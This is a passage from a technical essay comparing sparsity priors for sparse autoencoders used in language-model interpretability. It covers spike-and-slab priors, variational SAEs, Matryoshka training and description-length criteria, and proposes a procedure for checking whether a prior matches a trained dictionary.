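with β₀ much larger than β₁. If the two are equal, this is the exponential prior behind the L1 penalty. Given a value z, the probability that it came from the slab is

w(z) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π)(β₀/β₁) exp(−(β₀ − β₁)z))

For a single atom with input a, the MAP estimate then satisfies

z = max(a − σ²β(z), 0), where β(z) = w(z)β₁ + (1 − w(z))β₀

This is soft thresholding, except that the amount subtracted depends on the size of the answer. With σ = 1, π = 1/256, β₀ = 20 and β₁ = 0.1, the amount subtracted changes as follows.

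| Value z | Probability that z came from the slab | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 20.0 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 14.2 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 5.1 |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.1 |

The mode sets inputs below about 4.8 to zero and reduces an input of 10 to 9.9, whereas an L1 penalty with the same threshold would reduce it to 5.2. The adaptive L1 weights of Chaudhry and colleagues give a latent the same weight on every token. With this prior, the shrinkage depends on the latent's value on each token, so a rare but strong latent keeps its strength. Bai and colleagues cite a proof that learning β in a single exponential prior cannot both adapt to sparsity and avoid shrinking large values.

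As β₀ grows, the prior approaches the point-mass spike-and-slab prior, but the posterior mode does not approach the L0 solution. The density at zero also grows, which raises the threshold to 5.7 at β₀ = 2,000 and without limit as β₀ increases further. The horseshoe prior has a more severe form of this problem because its density at zero is infinite.

The method also learns π by giving it its own prior. With the default Bai and colleagues recommend, the estimate of π is roughly the share of non-zero coefficients. Regression has one set of coefficients, so it needs only one π. An SAE could have one for each latent, which would let firing rates differ between latents, or one for each token, which would let the number of active latents differ between tokens. With a separate π for each latent and the settings above, a latent that fires on 7.4% of tokens has a threshold of 4.1, and one that fires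 on 0.045% has a threshold of 5.2.

### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids the mode altogether. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution for each latent, and its loss adds to the reconstruction error the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far that distribution is from the prior. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, use a spike-and-slab version. The encoder gives each latent a probability ω of being on, and a mean m and standard deviation s for its strength if it is. With a slab of width 1, each latent adds

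(ω/2)(s² + m² − 1 − log s²) + ω log(ω/π) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − π))

Switching a latent from certainly off to certainly on raises the last two terms by log((1 − π)/π), the same penalty that the joint mode gives before multiplying by 2σ². The first term penalizes precision, which the joint mode does not. Once s is small, halving s raises this term by about 0.69. Solomon and colleagues applied the method to problems such as reconstructing images from tomography data, not to language models. Training is difficult because sampling an on/off state gives no gradient.

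The attempts on language-model activations have used Gaussian priors. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* trained a variational SAE with 2,048 latents on a one-layer model's activations, adding noise to every latent before TopK kept the largest 256. Explained variance fell from 90% to 33%. Removing the KL term recovered only 4% of that drop, so the noise caused nearly all of it. In an ordinary TopK SAE, the 256th and 257th largest activations typically differed by 0.0001, while the smallest noise the design allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05. At a moderate noise level, two passes over the same token selected sets of latents that overlapped little more than random sets would.

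Existing code often fixes the variance and never samples, which reduces the KL term to a squared penalty on the activations. This penalty undesirably favors duplicates, because splitting a strength c equally between two identical atoms lowers the penalty from c² to c²/2. The paper suggests moving the noise into the selection step or using a spike-and-slab prior, but tests neither. Its negative result is therefore evidence against one way of combining sampling with TopK, but is little evidence for or against sparse priors.

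*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had more success with a modified VAE called VAEase. In an ordinary VAE, an unneeded latent has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation s near 1, so it is pure noise and the decoder has to ignore it. A linear decoder can't ignore a latent on one input without ignoring it on all of them. VAEase multiplies each latent by 1 − s before decoding, which brings it close to 0 only on the inputs where it is unneeded. The results on about two million activation vectors from a Pythia model were as follows.

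| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| TopK | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase learns the noise variance, which in an SAE is absorbed into the penalty weight λ. Its prior is an ordinary Gaussian with no spike, so sparse codes evidently do not require a sparse prior. The count of active latents depends on a cut-off that Lu and colleagues chose from the trained model's outputs, so the comparison with TopK is not exact. They also did not study interpretability, the property most users of SAEs care about.

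### Ordering latents by generality

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by training early latents to reconstruct the input without later ones. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* sums ten losses per batch. One uses the whole dictionary, and each of the others uses only the latents up to a randomly chosen point in the order.

The parent and child features from the discussion of absorption show why this helps. Suppose the parent fires on 25% of inputs, and the child fires on 5% of inputs and only when the parent does. Both fire at strength 1, and the penalty is L0.

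| Loss | Parent latent always fires with its feature | Child latent absorbs the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Both latents | 0.30λ | 0.25λ |
| Parent latent alone | 0.05 + 0.25λ | 0.10 + 0.20λ |
| Sum | 0.05 + 0.55λ | 0.10 + 0.45λ |

With the usual loss, in the first row, absorption has the lower loss for every λ. With the sum, it has the lower loss only if λ is above 0.5. However, the short prefix encourages feature hedging because it is a very narrow dictionary. This hedging may be why parent latents in the post's toy model fired more strongly when their children were present.

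Otherwise the toy model worked as intended. Its features formed a tree, and each Matryoshka latent fired whenever its feature was present, while a standard SAE's latents sometimes failed to. The post also describes SAEs trained on a four-layer language model of simple stories. A small SAE had a latent for female names and words such as "she" and "girl". In SAEs with 25,000 latents, the closest standard latent fired only on variants of "she", whereas a Matryoshka latent had a correlation of 0.98 with the small SAE's latent.

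This is only loosely a prior on which latents are general, because the method also changes the likelihood. When only a prefix is in use, everything the later latents would explain counts as noise. Each latent's squared contribution to the reconstruction determines the order, so the "general" latents are the frequent and strong ones, which may not be abstract.

Other designs put the structure elsewhere:

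- Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, rank latents by strength on each token and train every prefix of that ranking to reconstruct well. On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE matched or beat separate SAEs trained for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. Since the ranking changes from token to token, it does not encode which latent is the parent of which.
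- Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, divide the latents into five groups and halve the penalty from each group to the next. If the penalty is L1 and the noise level is fixed, the prior mean strength in the last group is 16 times that in the first. They report less absorption.
- *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) gives each top-level latent its own low-level ones. On the word "Bayesian", one active top-level latent responds most to words such as "Jacobian" and "Dirichlet", and a low-level latent beneath it to "sinusoidal" and "trigonometric".

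A more direct remedy is to include the correlations in the prior, with a coupling for every pair of latents. The Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues fitted after training has this form. But 16,384 latents have about 134 million pairs, while an SAE of that size on Gemma 2 2B has about 75 million encoder and decoder weights in total. In practice, the couplings must be heavily restricted, for example to pairs within small groups.

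### Choosing the shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to compare dictionaries by description length, the number of bits needed to send the latents to someone who already has the decoder. With D latents and B bits for each strength, a simple upper bound per token is

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

An SAE for GPT-2 with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength needs 1,405 bits, whereas sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens has an L0 of 1 but needs about 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 for this last case because they multiply the bits for the strength by the bits that identify the latent, instead of adding them.) Minimising description length therefore favours the SAE over this dictionary, while minimising L0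 alone would favour the dictionary. The comparison is somewhat generous to the SAE, which loses 7% of the variance.

Every prior over latents corresponds exactly to a code for them, because the best code for an outcome of probability p has a length of −log₂ p bits. The scaled penalty λR(z)/2σ² is the length of that code, up to units and a constant. This lets us measure in bits how much longer a wrong prior makes the code. Suppose there are 16,384 latents, with 64 active on average. If all have the same firing rate, specifying which are active takes about 604 bits per token. If the rates in fact fall as 1/rank, a code that uses the right rates needs only about 390, so assuming equal rates would waste about a third of the bits.

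Description length also bears on absorption, though less decisively than one might hope. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that if every bird is an animal, it is cheaper to send "bird" only when "animal" is on. For the earlier example of a parent feature for words starting with S (5% of tokens) and a child feature for "short" (0.1%), the on/off states cost:

| Latents | Code | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
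| True features | Independent | 0.29780 |
| Child absorbs parent | Independent | 0.29354 |
| True features | Child sent only if parent is on | 0.29347 |

With an independent code, the shortest description still uses absorption. Under the hierarchical code, the true features have the shorter description, but by only 0.00007 bits. Encoding feature strengths can reverse this advantage, because the true features require two strengths whenever "short" occurs. At 7 bits each, that adds 0.007 bits per token unless the code can predict the child's strength from the parent's.

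Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with the same error, the one with the shortest description had atoms that looked like pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries had atoms that looked like whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments. These results make sense, but finding strokes in digits is much easier than finding concepts in a language model.

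### What a different prior changed in vision

The choice of sparsity penalty can affect which atoms are learned from natural images, although Olshausen and Field found that three penalties gave similar ones. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues, 2023) compared L1 with three penalties closer to L0 on patches from 137 photographs. At equal reconstruction error, the penalty closest to L0 gave sparser codes and more varied atoms, including long edges and round centre-surround patterns that were mostly missing under L1.

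They then raised the L1 penalty until its codes were as sparse as those from the L0-like penalty. Its atoms became equally varied, although its error roughly tripled. Relaxing the L0-like penalty to L1's original sparsity removed most, but not all, of the variety from its atoms. The number of active atoms therefore explains most of the difference between the dictionaries' contents, and the shape of the penalty explains a smaller part. When they swapped dictionaries between methods, each method reconstructed about as well with another method's atoms as with its own, so reconstruction error could not have identified the right dictionary.

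Berkes, Turner and Sahani, in *On Sparsity and Overcompleteness in Image Models*, came closer to a proper Bayesian comparison. They gave the coefficients a heavy-tailed Student-t prior and used Bayesian model selection to choose both its sparsity and the number of atoms. Extremely sparse distributions fitted natural images best, with a dictionary only modestly larger than the number of dimensions. SAE dictionaries are usually many times larger, but the result for image patches may not apply to language models.

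Differences between priors are larger in VAEs. In *Poisson Variational Autoencoder*, a Gaussian prior produced atoms like those of principal component analysis, many of them noisy. A Laplace prior produced oriented edges along with many noisy atoms, and Poisson-distributed latents produced edges about as clean as those from sparse coding. The evidence for spike-and-slab priors is harder to interpret. *Nonlinear Spike-And-Slab Sparse Coding for Interpretable Image Encoding* applied one to 50,000 image patches, but it also combined atoms nonlinearly to model how objects hide one another, so any change in the atoms could come from the nonlinearity rather than the prior.

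### A procedure for checking a prior

A researcher can test a matching prior directly. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and about 64 active per token, a check could run as follows.

1. Train the SAE, then record its latents on a million tokens of new text. Estimate the noise variance from the reconstruction error and fit a slab to the non-zero strengths, since the flat slab behind L0 and TopK makes no prediction about them.
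2. Draw a million codes from the matching prior. For L0, switch each latent on with probability π and draw its strength from the slab. For TopK, choose 64 latents at random. For BatchTopK, let the number vary around 64, as Lubana and colleagues assume.
3. Decode these codes, add the noise and run the results through the encoder, so that step 4 compares estimates with estimates.
4. Compare the re-encoded codes with the recorded ones.
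5. Retrain under a rival prior with the same encoder, data and starting weights, using several random seeds.
6. Compare the two dictionaries by description length on new text, at equal reconstruction error, and by how well they recover known features.

The table gives what independent firing at equal rates predicts for step 4, before the encoder adds its own distortions.

| Quantity | Prediction |
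|---|---|
| Active latents per token | 64 ± 8 |
| Firings per latent in a million tokens | 3,906 ± 62 |
| Strengths | The fitted slab, the same for every latent |
| Joint firings of a given pair in a million tokens | 15 ± 4 |
| Joint firings of the most frequent pair | About 43 |

The measured firing rates already rule out the second row. The comparison of pairs should therefore use each latent's own rate. Otherwise, two latents will look dependent merely because both fire often.

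Step 5 is easy to get wrong. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* varied six minor implementation details one at a time, including the form of the encoder's bias and the initial scale of the decoder. Each change moved at least one metric by more than seven times the typical spread between seeds. If two priors are implemented with different code, a difference between the SAEs may be due entirely to the code.

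Step 6 is best done by scoring both dictionaries under both codes, because a dictionary trained under independence has an advantage when the code also assumes independence, as the absorption example shows. Synthetic data supply known features, but generating them also requires choosing a prior, so a rival prior should have to win under several generators. In a real model, token identities and first letters can serve as known features.

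### What the check cannot show

A failed check of the prior is more informative than a passed one, because the latents were trained partly to fit the prior, so some agreement is built in. For example, a TopK SAE fixes the number of active latents, so it will pass any test of that number.

Agreement with the prior can even be a sign that the dictionary is wrong. Absorption makes latents less dependent on one another, so an absorbed dictionary would score better than the correct one on a test of co-occurrence.

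A failed check does not show which assumption is wrong. The noise may not be Gaussian, or the one-pass encoder may have distorted the codes. Simulation accounts for the encoder's errors only on activation vectors like the simulated ones. The result may also vary between runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. Ordinary SAEs lack this guarantee, so the whole check needs to be repeated across seeds, since a mismatch in one run could be specific to that run.

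### The case for simple penalties

Richer priors require more computation. The Matryoshka SAEs in the post took 1.5 times as long to train as standard ones, and Temporal Feature Analysis needs an attention layer. The Matryoshka SAEs also often reconstructed only as well as a standard SAE 0.4 times their size, although some of that deficit comes from avoiding absorption. Every addition brings settings to choose, such as the distribution of prefix lengths or the width of a slab, and a researcher who tunes these until the latents look right is choosing the prior to fit their own expectations rather than the data.

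Simple penalties are also easier to train and diagnose. Sampling made the variational TopK SAE unusable. Adding a small L1 term to ordinary TopK made the top latents in GPT-2 reproducible. Some problems can be fixed without changing the prior, for example by removing the dominant direction from the input.

It is also unclear whether a better prior improves anything that people use SAEs for. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* compared one variational SAE, with fixed variance, to a TopK SAE on two metrics from the suite by Karvonen and colleagues. With the number of live latents matched, the variational SAE scored 0.10 against the TopK SAE's 0.02 on removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, and 0.11 against 0.19 on changing one class without affecting others. The variational SAE therefore did better on the first metric and worse on the second, so using only one of them would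 have hidden the disagreement. Chanin also found serious faults in both metrics.

The weak results of SAEs in classification and steering suggest that better reconstruction or interpretability scores may not carry over to practical tasks, though these results do not compare priors. For broad exploration, training with a simple penalty and several random seeds is a reasonable default. Matryoshka training is easier to justify when a conclusion depends on a general latent firing every time its concept appears, because it targets cases where the latent fails to do so.
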